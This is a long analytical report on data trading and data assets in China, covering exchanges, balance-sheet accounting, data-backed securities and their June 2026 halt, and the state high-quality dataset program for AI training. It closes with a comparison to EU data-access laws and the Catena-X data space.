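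Private contracts are also easier. JETRO notes that companies trading off-exchange can tailor the terms quickly and keep the details secret, although they run a greater risk of breaking the law. Exchanges add a review, paperwork and fees. Hou and Shi point out that a buyer and seller who meet through an exchange may then complete the deal without it. They conclude that an exchange cannot match dealers on cost, so it has to attract companies that value legal certainty or rely on the government to push companies to use it.

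Most of the active buyers and sellers on the exchanges that He and Arcesati studied were state-owned or had strong government connections. Officials sometimes introduced the parties or brokered the deal. As of 2023, government agencies and state-owned enterprises accounted for most of the data sold on the Guiyang exchange. Some of the recorded trade may therefore reflect official encouragement more than commercial demand.

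Large private technology companies have more to lose because they regard their data as a competitive advantage. The commission reports that they also distrust state-run services, especially after the regulatory crackdown on the industry that began in 2020. Hou and Shi write that these companies can earn more by keeping data on their own platforms and selling products or services based on it.

Smaller firms also fear theft. *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China*, a Sinocities newsletter article, draws on a researcher's month of conversations in China with AI founders and people in cloud companies and the public sector. Almost all of them laughed at the exchanges, and one called the policy "a vision, not reality." Companies feared that listing valuable data would invite regulation or let competitors steal it, and most preferred to buy proprietary training data. A manager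 at a cloud company said that in many situations contracts "are not seriously enforced".

These are informal conversations with an unstated number of people, and the article's source for "paltry" volumes is a commentary from 2022, before much of the growth. But their complaints match other accounts. *China is Making Data an Asset*, an event page from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, a research center at George Washington University, also reports that Chinese firms have not welcomed the policy, because compliance is complex, data is hard to value and they are concerned about security.

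Officials accept some of this criticism. At the December 2025 meeting they described exchange volumes as "still relatively small" and warned against treating the opening of an exchange as the creation of a market. They defend exchanges mainly for their other work, such as writing rules, checking compliance and bringing companies together. In *New Policy on Data Circulation Service Institutions Implemented* (China Business Journal, 2026), Tan Tianyi, a researcher at the Guangzhou Data Exchange, said the draft of the 2026 guidelines addressed the most critical bottleneck in getting value from data.

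That argument is reasonable but incomplete. Off-exchange traders also benefit from clearer rules and standard contracts, so an exchange could be useful to them without handling their deals. But better procedures will not help much if companies stay away because they distrust the state or the courts. Nobody has yet measured how much each of these reasons contributes.

### Sales of AI training data

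The official figures do not show how much AI training data the exchanges sell. The data-market section of the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), its annual report on digital development, gives no value for exchange sales or for sales of training data. Official statistics from August 2026 count high-quality datasets by number and size, according to Gulf Daily News (2026), which does not report how many were sold. Beijing's exchange reported about 300 such datasets at the end of 2024 but gave no sales figure. A total may exist in a less prominent publication.

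The best-documented sale of training data took place outside the exchanges. In 2026, the robot maker AgiBot (智元创新) signed a contract with a humanoid robot center in Hubei for several thousand hours of training data. More than 100 robots at the center practice tasks such as picking up cups and folding clothes, in 23 settings including a supermarket and a restaurant. AgiBot's robots became 50 percent more efficient at folding clothes after training on the data, according to JETRO.

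It made sense for the two sides to deal directly because the center can record new data for a customer's needs and keep supplying it, so the customer is buying a service as much as a finished dataset. The e-commerce company JD has launched its own platform for trading robot training data, which suggests that private platforms may become serious competitors to the exchanges in this field.

Developers spend large sums on commissioned work compared with the value of trade on the exchanges. The American recruiter Mercor took in about RMB 4.2 billion in the first half of 2026, twice what either the Beijing or the Guiyang exchange traded in all of 2023, in data of every kind. The exchanges have probably grown since then, but Mercor may still earn more from AI training than most of them handle in total.

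## Data on company balance sheets, and borrowing against it

Ministry of Finance rules in force since January 2024 let Chinese companies record their data as an asset on their balance sheets, even if nobody has offered to buy it. Some companies then borrow against the data. Heavily indebted companies controlled by local governments did this so eagerly that the stock exchanges stopped the fastest-growing form of this borrowing in June 2026.

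### When data counts as an asset

China's Ministry of Finance consulted on draft rules in December 2022 and adopted them in August 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Provisions on Accounting Treatment of Enterprise Data Resources*. The ministry's short English guide, *Introduction to Interim Provisions on Accounting Treatment of Enterprise Data Resources* (2024), sets out the tests for recording data as an asset. The company must legally own or control the data, the data must be very likely to bring it economic benefits, and the company must be able to measure the cost reliably. A registration certificate can help to prove control.

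How a company classifies data on its balance sheet depends on what it does with the data. Data held for sale in the ordinary course of business is inventory. This includes data that a company uses every day but ultimately intends to sell, according to Caixin's *China Clarifies How Businesses Should Account for Data Resources* (2023). Data that a company keeps for its own use, licenses to others or uses to provide a service is an intangible asset. For example, a company that compiles storm records to sell outright to an insurer has inventory, while one that charges insurers for access to the records has an intangible asset. Most of the data that listed companies have recorded is classed as intangible assets, so they probably plan to use or license it.

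Companies face stricter conditions when they create the data themselves. They can add development costs to the balance sheet only if the project is technically feasible and they have the intention, ability and resources to finish it. They must also explain how the data will earn money and measure the spending reliably. Money spent earlier, on exploring possible uses for the data, remains an expense.

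A company first records data at cost, meaning what it spent to obtain or prepare the data. At the end of 2025 the ministry and three other departments confirmed that this is the only basis companies may use for now, according to 环球网 (2026). Invoices and payroll records can support a cost, but evidence for the alternatives rarely exists. Estimates of future income depend on the company's own assumptions about growth, and market comparisons require records of similar sales. The company then amortizes an intangible asset, spreading its cost over its useful life, and writes the value down if the data loses its usefulness.

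The cost of data is a poor guide to its value. A hospital collects scans to treat patients, so it probably records the cost of making them as a cost of care. If it spends a little on tidying the files, its balance sheet shows only that sum, even if a medical AI developer would pay far more for the data. Another company could spend ten times as much cleaning records that nobody wants, and its balance sheet would show ten times the value until an auditor required a write-down.

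Under international accounting standards and US rules, companies normally treat the cost of generating data internally as an expense in the year they incur it, so the data never appears on the balance sheet. The difference from China's rules is smaller than it sounds, because international standards also allow companies to record some development costs as assets, and the Chinese ministry presents its own tests as the ordinary definition of an asset applied to data. The ministry's main change was to tell companies explicitly that data can meet that definition. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wants Congress to consider whether US standards should do the same. The international standard-setter has put intangible assets on its work plan, and China has offered to share its experience.

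### What recording data does to a company's accounts

Suppose a company spends 100 on cleaning data. If it treats the 100 as an expense, it has debts of 600 and assets of 1,000, so its debt ratio (debts divided by assets) is 60 percent. The table shows what changes if it instead records the 100 as an intangible asset and spreads the cost over five years.

| | Treated as an expense | Recorded as an asset |
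|---|---|---|
| Total assets at first | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Debt ratio at first | 60% | 54.5% |
| Charge against first-year profit | 100 | 20 |
| Debt ratio after one year | 60% | 55.6% |
| Charge in each of the next four years | 0 | 20 |
| Debt ratio after five years | 60% | 60% |

First-year profit is 80 higher, but profit is 20 lower in each of the next four years, so the five-year total is the same. The company's cash is the same either way. It can keep its ratio below 60 percent only by recording new spending as the old entry shrinks.

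The example assumes that all 100 passes the ministry's tests, that debts and other assets stay the same, and that there is no tax or write-down. It also assumes that the company has 1,000 in assets after paying for the cleaning. If it had 1,000 before paying, its ratio would rise to 66.7 percent if it treated the 100 as an expense and stay at 60 percent if it recorded the 100 as an asset. If the data were inventory, the full 100 would stay on the balance sheet until the company sold the data or wrote it down.

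### Who has recorded data

By December 2025, 136 companies listed on mainland China's stock markets had recorded data worth RMB 3.8 billion (about $560 million) on their balance sheets, an average of RMB 28 million each, according to the commission. The big telecoms operators and iFlytek, an AI company known for speech recognition, recorded the largest sums. The credit rating agency Dagong (大公国际) reported in May 2026 that Beijing had 27 of the listed companies, more than anywhere else.

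Another 417 unlisted companies had recorded data on their balance sheets by March 2026, only 56 more than a year earlier. Over 300 of the 417 were local state firms. Some of this reflects official direction. The National Data Administration announced in 2024 that it would work with the state-assets regulator on how state firms collect, share and use data. In 2025, the Ministry of Finance began a pilot on managing data assets with 16 provincial and municipal governments and several major state-owned enterprises.

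The commission also points out that recording data as an asset improves a company's debt ratio, but the effect is usually tiny. A company with RMB 6 billion of debts and RMB 10 billion of assets that records RMB 20 million of data lowers its ratio from 60 to 59.9 percent. Caixin's *China’s Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market* (2026) likewise finds that the entries have not materially changed companies' balance sheets. For an indebted company, the greater attraction is probably that it can pledge the recorded data as new collateral.

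The companies that need this most are local government financing vehicles, which local governments set up to borrow for roads, utilities and other projects outside their official budgets. The International Monetary Fund estimated this "hidden" debt at 41 percent of China's GDP in 2024. Income from land sales, which local governments have long relied on, has weakened.

Borrowing has also become harder for the vehicles. In late April 2026 the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges added three conditions for their bond issues, according to Caixin's *Stricter Bond Reviews Squeeze China’s Local Government Financing Vehicles* (2026). A vehicle needs an average return on assets above 1 percent, positive operating cash flow in the last financial year, and no major asset restructuring in the previous 12 months. Only 11 district- and county-level issuers won approval in the following two months.

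### Loans against data

Banks have made only a few loans against data, and some are very small. In October 2026 Bank of Chongqing lent RMB 1.05 million (about $160,000) to a private logistics company that pledged its data (华龙网, a Chongqing news site). The local branch of the central bank and a district finance office guided the bank. In a survey of 1,049 holders of data intellectual property certificates in Zhejiang, 171 had made some commercial use of the data. About 25 of those, or 2.4 percent of the whole sample, had used it to support borrowing (shares from Huang and colleagues).

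Banks have good reasons to be cautious, including the shortage of comparable sales. Li Yongzhuo, a lawyer at Shengting Law Firm, told Caixin that companies seldom trade their most valuable data openly, and that the data that does circulate tends to be worth little. More than half of Zhejiang registrants said they would have sold their registered data for less than RMB 100,000 (about $15,000).

Data also causes problems as collateral after the bank has lent the money. Sheng Jing of the Beijing data exchange said banks have limited ability to track whether data has lost its relevance or whether the borrower has passed it to someone else. If a bank seizes a dataset after a default, the borrower and its customers may still have copies.

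Some attempts to borrow against data fail before they reach a bank. A financing vehicle in Zhejiang planned to record data from its parking lots, including traffic flows, payments and vehicle records, on its balance sheet and borrow against it. The plan stalled almost immediately because the company could not pass the legal compliance checks.

### Securities that carry a data label

Much more money came from asset-backed securities. In an ordinary deal, a company puts assets that produce steady income, such as car loans, into a separate legal entity. The entity sells securities to investors and repays them from that income, so repayment depends much more on the assets than on the company that once owned them.

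Most of the Chinese "data" securities worked differently. In one version that an intermediary advertised, a trust company would lend RMB 50 million to 100 million to each of ten financing vehicles from the same region for two to three years. The vehicles would pledge data to the trust, but investors would rely on the vehicles to repay the loans, much as with any other lending to them.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's first issue of data-asset-enabled asset-backed securities raised RMB 510 million in July 2025. Yicai's *First Data-Asset-Enabled ABS Issued on the Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2025) reports that the underlying assets were accounts receivable, money customers owed for past sales. According to Caixin, the first data-backed issue to be widely recognized in the industry was rated AAA, the top credit rating, largely because China Zheshang Bank guaranteed it.

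Issuers raised RMB 4.6 billion from 11 products in 2025 and RMB 15.4 billion from 21 products in the first five months of 2026, about RMB 20 billion ($3 billion) in all. That is five times the value of the data that all the listed companies had recorded. The comparison is rough, because many of the borrowers are unlisted and lenders may use appraisals that exceed cost, but it suggests that something besides data supported most of this borrowing.

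Only one issue is known to have relied solely on income from data. It received approval in February 2026 and raised RMB 532 million in May, less than 3 percent of the total. A state-owned financial company guaranteed repayment in case the income fell short. The average interest rate was 2.29 percent, which probably reflects investors' trust in the guarantor more than their view of the data.

### The halt of June 2026

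In April 2026 regulators first asked underwriters, the firms that arrange these issues, to limit applications, but this did little to reduce demand. In May the research institute of the National Audit Office warned of distorted data prices and gaps in the law.

On June 3 the exchanges told underwriters to stop filing applications. According to 财新网's *数据资产ABS被暂停 城投套利融资受质疑* (2026), the exchanges also stopped issuing approval documents for projects that had already passed review, and issuers that already had those documents might face delays. The instruction was "window guidance", the informal and usually unpublished advice that Chinese regulators give financial firms.

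Caixin's *China Halts Data-Backed Securities to Curb Local Debt Arbitrage* (2026) attributes the concern to financing vehicles turning hard-to-trade loans into easily tradable securities, which let them avoid limits on local borrowing. In the pooled deals, it was sometimes unclear who held the data and who was borrowing. One banker said the data often served mainly to meet procedural requirements, and that in some cities municipal guarantee companies had used up their credit quotas.

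Exchanges had accepted 206 applications in 2026 before the halt, compared with 48 in all of 2025. An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page gives a planned total of RMB 414 billion for 2026. That figure may be wrong, because it implies about RMB 2 billion per application, nearly three times the average issue that year.

The halt probably still stands. In August the commission described new issues as paused, and there were no public reports of a resumption by early December. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) added a chapter on real estate when it revised its rules for asset-backed securities in July. *从债权 ABS到机构间 REITs*, a law firm commentary by 王, 郑 and colleagues (2026), lists the types of asset that the rules cover, which include data centers as buildings but not data. Securities built on trust loans could still fit under the existing rules for debts, so the omission is not a ban. The exchanges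 gave the order to halt informally, so they could also lift it without an announcement.

On June 8, five days after the order, the National Data Administration published a plan for industry datasets that still encourages companies to explore loans, securities and trusts based on them, 中国证券报 (2026) reported. Industry insiders quoted in 每经网's *数据资产ABS申报收紧 严防城投变相“假融资”* (2026) described the halt as a correction aimed at ordinary debt labelled as data financing, and said future deals should depend on whether the data produces real, stable and verifiable cash flow.

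The financing vehicles still have a reason to look for new ways to borrow. They issued RMB 136 billion of bonds in November 2026, 36 percent less than in October, according to 东方财富网's *11月城投债发行环比锐减36%！政策收官仅剩7个月 城投经营成色迎市场检验* (2026). Some of that fall may reflect weaker demand for funds, since more vehicles are giving up their government financing role.

### Do the rules reward useful data?

So far, companies have benefited from the rules mainly by spending money on data and having a guarantor. A company can record data on its balance sheet without showing that anyone could train a model on it. Investors in most of the securities had little reason to ask whether the data was usable for training, because they expected the borrower or the guarantor to repay them. Financing vehicles made more use of the securities than technology companies, which hold far more of the data that AI developers want.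 None of the loans and securities described above is known to have paid for training data.

Defenders of the policy can point to a benefit that does not depend on borrowing. The commission suggests that organizations may take better care of what they formally account for. To record data, a company has to find out what data it holds, show that it controls the data and work out what the data cost. An AI developer would want much of the same information before licensing the data. The parking-lot case partly supports this argument, because trying to record the data exposed weaknesses in how the company managed it. A strict regulator could make companies fix such problems before they borrow.

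The rules could do more to help developers find useful data. Companies must publish the cost, amortization and write-downs of the data on their balance sheets, but they can choose whether to describe its types, sources and uses. A developer reading the accounts may therefore learn that a manufacturer has RMB 30 million of data, but not whether it consists of machine readings or customer addresses.

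The commission also argues that these early deals are building experience in documenting and monitoring data while keeping possible losses small. This argument is more persuasive for the one issue repaid from data income than for the others, which mostly gave lenders practice in assessing financing vehicles and guarantors. If a lender's repayment depended on license fees from AI developers, it would have to find out whether the data improved their models. An October 2026 research note, summarized by the financial site 中财网, recommends that state firms do something similar by raising money against contracts and unpaid bills for data products that already have customers. According to the note, the law still lacks clear rules on transferring rights to such income and on what happens to those rights after a default.

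## How the Chinese state builds and supplies datasets for AI training

Registration, exchanges and accounting rules encourage Chinese companies to do more with data they already hold. The government also runs a program to produce datasets for training AI. Officials choose which fields to cover, develop the labeling industry, keep a national catalogue, subsidize some purchases and publish lists of the data that developers want. They also let selected companies process government records. By August 2026, officials had counted more than 126,000 high-quality datasets. Most of that data cannot be text, so it is probably more useful for robots and industrial models than for general language models.

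### The June 2026 plan

The official definition of a high-quality dataset is processed data that developers can use directly to train AI models and that improves the models' performance. The aim of training models for particular industries goes back at least to the National Data Administration's *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×"*, which covers 2024 to 2026. In early 2026, the industry ministry launched pilots for manufacturing datasets, according to *Industrial Data Foundation to Boost AI-powered Manufacturing* (Tang, 2026). In April, the ministry and the National Data Administration began a campaign to develop models and data together, with datasets as a core task, 环球网 reported.

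The National Data Administration signed the main plan, *关于推进行业高质量数据集建设行动的实施方案* (2026), on June 3 and published it on June 8. The final text covers 19 established fields, including manufacturing, healthcare, finance and public security, and five newer ones: low-altitude aviation (drones and air taxis), robots, self-driving vehicles, marine technology and biomanufacturing. Some sources give different counts because the April draft, translated as the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan* (2026), had only 18 established fields. The final text added social credit, the government's system for recording how reliably people and companies meet their obligations. Press reports such as *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) named only some of the fields.

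The plan has six parts, which officials call actions.

| Action | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Build capacity | Firms that lead a supply chain build datasets with their suppliers and open them to smaller firms. Officials list existing data and unmet needs. |
| Improve labeling | Software and people share the work, and certified experts label difficult subjects. |
| Raise quality | China adopts national standards, and one evaluation of a dataset counts everywhere in the country. |
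| Put datasets to use | Companies use models in real settings, collect the data this generates and train the models on it. |
| Manage datasets | Officials run a national catalogue and develop rules on rights, copyright and ethics. |
| Earn money from datasets | Companies sell subscriptions and custom datasets, swap data for models, and raise finance against datasets. |

By the end of 2028, officials want datasets proven in real use, along with model projects, leading data companies, tools and standards. The summary in People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions* (2026) also gives no figures for these aims, so almost any outcome could count as success. Some provinces have been more specific. Jiangsu, a large manufacturing province, aims to build around 100 industry datasets and apply more than 10 large industrial models by 2027, according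 to *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for "Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing"* (2026).

The agency changed its position on copyright between the draft and the final plan. In April it proposed to "appropriately expand the boundaries of fair use", which would have let developers train on more works without permission. The June text drops this proposal and promotes the "orderly" use of copyrighted works for training, with better rules for licensing them and dividing the income. Developers will probably have to pay for more Chinese books and journals than the draft implied.

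The agency also wants to create a "market consensus" on paying for data, which suggests that many Chinese companies still expect to get it cheaply or free. Under the plan, officials will explore pricing data by the token. Tokens are easy to count, but their number is a poor guide to value, since a page of expert reasoning can be worth more to a developer than a thousand pages of routine reports. 环球网 cites estimates from Accenture and others that put China's market for AI training datasets at RMB 12.3 billion (about $1.8 billion) in 2025, out of RMB 45.7 billion worldwide.

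It is unclear how much public money will follow. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2026), an entry in a database of government measures that affect trade, classes the plan as state aid of an unspecified kind. The April draft called for local governments to arrange funds for buying data, and for government departments and state-owned enterprises to budget for such purchases.

### The labeling cities

A label tells the training software what a piece of data shows, such as the outline of a tumor on a scan or the step a robot is performing. The government chose Chengdu, Shenyang, Hefei, Changsha, Haikou, Baoding and Datong as the seven pilot cities for data labeling (吴 and 刘, 2026, *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集12万个*). By the end of June 2026, about 140,000 people worked in labeling in these cities, and they had labeled more than 119 petabytes (119 million gigabytes) of data.

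That is about 850 gigabytes per worker, or more than 200 billion tokens each if it were text. Nobody could read that much, so the cities must be labeling mainly images, video and sensor readings, with software doing much of the labeling. The June plan encourages having a model label the data first and a person correct it, or a person label it and a model check it.

Officials also want experts to write and label post-training material in subjects that require professional knowledge, the kind of work that American recruiters such as Mercor sell to frontier developers. This would require a different workforce from the one the cities have built up, and the plan includes new college courses and a certification system for experts.

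More labeling zones will follow in other regions. The April draft warned local governments not to rush into the industry and duplicate each other's low-level work. The final version's section on these zones omits the warning, although a similar rush left China with dozens of underused data exchanges.

### Public data franchising

Government bodies hold large collections of records on traffic, weather, land, health insurance and companies. The June plan calls for combining more of this public data with industry data to build datasets. Local governments often grant a chosen operator the right to process their data and sell products made from it, instead of processing it themselves. This arrangement is called public data franchising.

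In January 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, and the National Data Administration issued trial rules for these grants. A government body must choose the operator through a tender or another competitive procedure, and the grant normally lasts no more than five years. Pricing rules from the same month cap the operator's charges at a level that covers its costs and a reasonable profit. Local governments have often chosen companies they own. Shanghai, for example, relies on Shanghai Data Group, which the city founded in 2022.

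The risk of a local monopoly is high. A city has only one set of toll or insurance records, so a developer who dislikes an exclusive operator's terms cannot go elsewhere. The price cap limits how much the operator can overcharge, but the operator can still serve buyers slowly, favor a sister company or leave difficult records unprocessed. A city that owns the operator also has less reason to punish it.

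Local governments can defend exclusive franchises by arguing that an operator might not pay to clean and secure records that a competitor can also sell. But data is non-rival, so a second operator could work on the same records at the same time. A short exclusive period followed by open access on equal terms would preserve most of the incentive to clean and secure the data. Splitting the franchise by field would help less, because the health operator would still be the only seller of health data.

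The national guide to data standards, *国家数据标准体系建设指南* (2024), also calls for China to have standards for public data franchising by the end of 2026, and outside organizations able to rate operators' performance. Ratings could help a city decide whether to renew a contract, but they will be less useful if no other company has had a chance to learn how to manage the data.

### Finding and buying datasets

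The government's national catalogue of datasets for developers, the National Dataset Management Service Platform, opened for a trial period on April 29, 2026 (Hoffman 2026, *Databases Centralized for AI Development*). A research institute under the National Data Administration runs it. Suppliers use the platform to publish datasets and have their quality evaluated, developers search it, and officials use it to monitor how datasets are built. The datasets stay with their holders, an arrangement that officials call "physically distributed but logically centralized".

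By August, the platform listed a little over 1,700 datasets, just over 1 percent of those the government says exist. The count comes from 金融界's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超12.6万个，总体量超1815PB* (2026), an AI-generated article whose other numbers match those of the state news agency Xinhua. The platform was only four months old, so its share may grow. Owners may also be reluctant to publish their data. Official standards rate data from a company's internal systems as highly sensitive, and this is the data developers have the most trouble finding elsewhere.

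Shanghai's economy and information technology commission offers vouchers for computing power, the use of other companies' models, and training data (上海市经济信息化委, 2026). Organizations that operate in Shanghai and develop or apply AI models can claim back part of what they spend on high-quality data.

To qualify for a data voucher, the buyer must purchase from an unrelated company, which stops a corporate group from selling data to itself to collect the subsidy. The buyer submits an accountant's audit with the contract, invoices, bank receipts and proof of delivery. It must promise to use the data only for its own model work and to respect copyright and privacy law. It can't claim a voucher for a project that another city fund has already subsidized, and the city can take the money back if the buyer breaks the rules.

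The notice does not require buyers to use a data exchange, so they can use the vouchers for the private contracts through which most Chinese companies buy data. The city plans four rounds of applications in 2026. The notice does not give the share of the cost that the city will cover or the maximum payment, so it is hard to judge how much the vouchers affect a developer's budget. The vouchers do not help developers that make their own data.

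Beijing publishes lists of the data that developers want. The latest, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单* (2026), has 65 entries. Of these, 19 cover medicine, 16 cover robots and world models (AI models that learn to predict how a physical scene will change), 12 cover images, video, speech and language, and eight cover manufacturing. The remaining 10 range from satellite images of fires to records of cyberattacks.

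Some requests are very specific. One developer wants science questions that a chosen model answers correctly at most 45 percent of the time, so that the model can still learn from them. Another wants 30,000 hours of speech in Chinese dialects. Another request is for fight scenes with visible sweat, muscles that deform on impact and no faked blows.

The list is only a rough guide to demand. It includes no buyers or prices. An entry on a robot arm describes data that the supplier has already recorded, so it reads more like an offer than a request. The entry on photographs of patients' tongues, which doctors of traditional Chinese medicine use in diagnosis, still contains the question "Will this do?" Officials evidently collected the entries without checking them closely.

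### What 126,000 datasets amount to

Official counts have risen quickly. Hoffman quotes the June 2025 figures from a National Data Administration guide. The figures for the end of 2025 come from 每经网, those for June 2026 from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), and those for August from Xinhua's *China's data economy hits 6.78tr yuan amid AI boom* (2026).

| Date | Datasets | Total volume | Average size |
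|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over 35,000 | Over 400 petabytes | 11 terabytes |
| End of 2025 | Over 100,000 | About 890 petabytes (estimate) | 9 terabytes |
| June 2026 | About 120,000 | Over 1,565 petabytes | 13 terabytes |
| August 2026 | Over 126,000 | Over 1,815 petabytes | 14 terabytes |

The volume for the end of 2025 is an estimate because officials gave it only as 310 times the digital holdings of the National Library of China. They put the June 2026 volume at 547 times those holdings, which implies holdings of about 2.9 petabytes. The estimate assumes the holdings were the same size on both dates.

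Adding 65,000 datasets in the second half of 2025 would have meant completing about 350 a day, so many of them probably existed already and gained the official label after the agency published its guide that August. The definition was loose enough to allow this. In September 2025 the state research institute 中国工业互联网研究院 (2025) wrote in *工业高质量数据集研究报告* that the concept of a high-quality industrial dataset was unclear and the standards for grading one were incomplete. Jiangsu's target of 100 datasets by 2027 also suggests that its officials use a stricter definition than the one behind the national count.

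In 2026 the pattern reversed. The number of datasets rose by about a quarter in eight months, while their total volume doubled. Either the new datasets are much larger than the old ones, or holders have added a lot of data to existing ones.

The official total is far too large to be text. At four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 terabytes, which is somewhat more than K2-V2 was pre-trained on. The official total is 30,000 times that, and about 1,500 times the world's stock of good public text, which Villalobos et al. estimated at 300 trillion tokens in 2024.

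The average dataset size supports the same conclusion. A dataset of 14 terabytes would hold about 3.6 trillion tokens of text, nearly a third of the tokens used to train K2-V2. As video at 5 megabits per second, a common rate for online streaming, it would be about 6,400 hours, a plausible size for a collection of driving or robot recordings. Most of the total must therefore be images, video, sensor readings, scientific measurements or duplicates. If a hospital's scans appear in its own dataset, in a regional collection and in a labeled version, officials could count them three times, and the announcements do not explain how officials avoid this.

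The total could still contain a useful amount of text, because text takes up little space. Even if only one byte in ten thousand were text, there would be enough for three training runs of 15 trillion tokens each. The volume alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the program helps language model developers.

### Which models the data suits

Chinese standards divide high-quality datasets into general knowledge, from sources such as encyclopedias and internet platforms; industry knowledge, from papers and reports; and specialist knowledge, from companies' internal systems. The June plan covers industry and specialist knowledge but leaves out general knowledge, which supplies most pre-training text, so it does little about the shortage of Chinese text.

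Beijing's list is similar. Only three of its 65 entries are mainly requests for text to train general language models. These cover a mixture of medical records, books, journals and exam papers; difficult science questions; and writing in eight languages, including Arabic, Czech and Thai. Most of the other buyers want data for narrower purposes, such as detecting faults in a generator, inspecting ships or reading chest scans.

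Frontier developers could still use some of this material. Their models also learn from images and video, and post-training can benefit from a small set of expert examples. One Beijing entry requests a record of how experienced doctors reason through difficult cases, which might improve a general model's medical answers. But a factory's temperature readings are of little use to a chatbot unless someone adds an explanation.

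Robots need state-supplied data more than chatbots do, because the web contains very little of the data used to train them. A web page can describe how to fold a shirt, but it doesn't record the position of each finger joint or the force of the grip. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, has called high-quality datasets a key foundation for robots that perceive, decide and act, according to News.cn's *National Data Administration* (2026).

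Local governments and companies have responded with robot-training centers, such as the one in Hubei that supplied AgiBot. At these centers, a person typically steers a robot through a task by remote control while cameras and sensors record the scene, each joint's movement and the instruction. Developers then train a model to produce the movements from the images and the instruction.

One entry in Beijing's March 2026 list calls for recordings that capture data from every sensor at least 30 times a second, with the sensors' clocks no more than 16 milliseconds apart. If the images lag behind the movements, the model learns to close the robot's hand at the wrong moment. Developers also want cheaper substitutes for these recordings, such as data from simulated robots and first-person video of human hands.

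Sharing these centers makes good economic sense because each developer would otherwise have to pay for its own robots, operators and mock kitchens, and several developers can train on the same recording. Sharing is harder when developers' robots have different bodies. One entry on Beijing's third list is for recordings from a single model of arm, the UR7e, and a developer with another arm might have to convert the data or do without it. A center that records on several kinds of robot is useful to more developers but has less data for each kind.

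### Has a state dataset improved a model?

Under the official definition, a high-quality dataset must improve models' performance, so in principle someone should have measured the gain from each of the 126,000 datasets. The June plan includes a method for this that combines checks on the data with feedback from models trained on it. The announcements of the national totals give only the number and size of the datasets.

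The clearest published gain is still the 50 percent rise in AgiBot's clothes-folding efficiency after its robots trained on the Hubei data. This is encouraging for robot training, but it covers one task, and the published account does not define efficiency as speed, success rate or both. It is also unclear how much the robots would have improved with the same amount of AgiBot's own recordings. To measure what a dataset adds, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it and test both versions on tasks that neither had practiced.

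More results may come from local pilots. In 2025 Shanghai's data bureau invited proposals for two-year dataset projects that must show a practical use for the data and test the national standards (上海市数据局, 2025). Applications closed at the end of October 2025, so the projects are unlikely to finish before late 2027.

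## How EU data spaces give access to data

EU law mostly grants access to data and control over its use, and creates no general ownership of data. China lets a company register a right to sell its records, whereas the EU's main laws determine when a company must share records it would rather keep and what the recipient may do with them. In data spaces, the voluntary part of the system, holders keep their data and share it under common rules. So far there is little public evidence that AI developers have trained on data from these spaces.

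### What the three main laws require

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Makers of connected products, such as cars, tractors and factory machines | Give users the data their product generates, and send it to a company the user chooses | September 2025 |
| Data Governance Act | Public bodies and data intermediaries | Public bodies follow fair terms if they let others re-use protected data; intermediaries notify an authority and stay neutral | September 2023 |
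| European Health Data Space regulation | Hospitals and other holders of health data | Supply data to a national body, which lets approved users analyze it | March 2029 for most data, March 2031 for genomic and some other data |

The Data Act affects industry most. Suppose a haulage company leases trucks that record engine temperature, braking and fuel use. As the user of the trucks, it can demand this data from the manufacturer free of charge. It can also have the manufacturer send the data to an AI firm that predicts breakdowns. The manufacturer may ask the AI firm for reasonable compensation. The AI firm may use the data only for purposes it has agreed with the haulage company, and may not use it to build a rival truck.

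The right covers the trucks' readings but not the conclusions the manufacturer has drawn from them. The manufacturer can insist that trade secrets be kept confidential, and can refuse to share them if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to design new products so that users can easily access the data.

This right is of limited use to frontier developers. Each request covers one user's machines, so a developer that wants readings from a million vehicles must first get their users to agree. The law also bars "gatekeepers", large platforms subject to special EU competition rules, from receiving data this way. Gatekeepers include Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft. They can still negotiate directly with manufacturers.

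The Data Governance Act covers data that public bodies cannot simply publish because it contains personal details, trade secrets or material under other people's copyright. Public bodies do not have to let anyone use this data. If they do, they must offer fair terms, and they can grant exclusive rights only in narrow cases and for no more than 12 months. Chinese cities, by comparison, can franchise their data to an operator for up to five years.

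Public data without these complications falls under an older law, the Open Data Directive. Since June 2024 public bodies have had to release "high-value" datasets, such as maps, weather records and company registers, for free and in machine-readable form. The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025) planned to add legal, judicial and administrative data in 2026. This data could be useful for pre-training, because court rulings and official reports contain a lot of careful text in many languages, though crawlers have probably collected much of it already.

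### How a request works in Catena-X

German carmakers, suppliers and software companies founded Catena-X, a data space for the car industry, in 2021. If a carmaker wants to know the carbon emissions from making a seat, its software looks up the seat maker in a directory of members and requests the seat maker's catalogue, which lists the data on offer and the terms for each item.

The seat maker's software first checks who is asking. Each member receives a unique business number and digital credentials after proving that it is a real company and agreeing to the common rules. A company without the right credentials does not see the offer.

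Software can read the terms. They might let only members who have signed a particular agreement use the emissions figure, and only to calculate a car's carbon footprint. If the carmaker accepts, both sides record a contract. People usually settle the underlying terms in advance, so the exchange can take seconds.

A program called a connector does this work at each end. Once the contract exists, the carmaker's connector gets temporary permission to fetch the figure from the seat maker's server, and the data passes directly between the two companies. The seat maker may have obtained a figure from its own steel supplier through a separate contract, so the carmaker doesn't have to learn who supplied the steel.

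Connectors can block outsiders, but they cannot control what the carmaker does with a file after it arrives. The seat maker then depends on its contract, like any other seller of data. Some data spaces therefore let the user run calculations where the data is stored, as some sellers on Chinese exchanges do. This protects the data better, but the holder needs enough computing power and has to check that the result does not reveal the underlying records.

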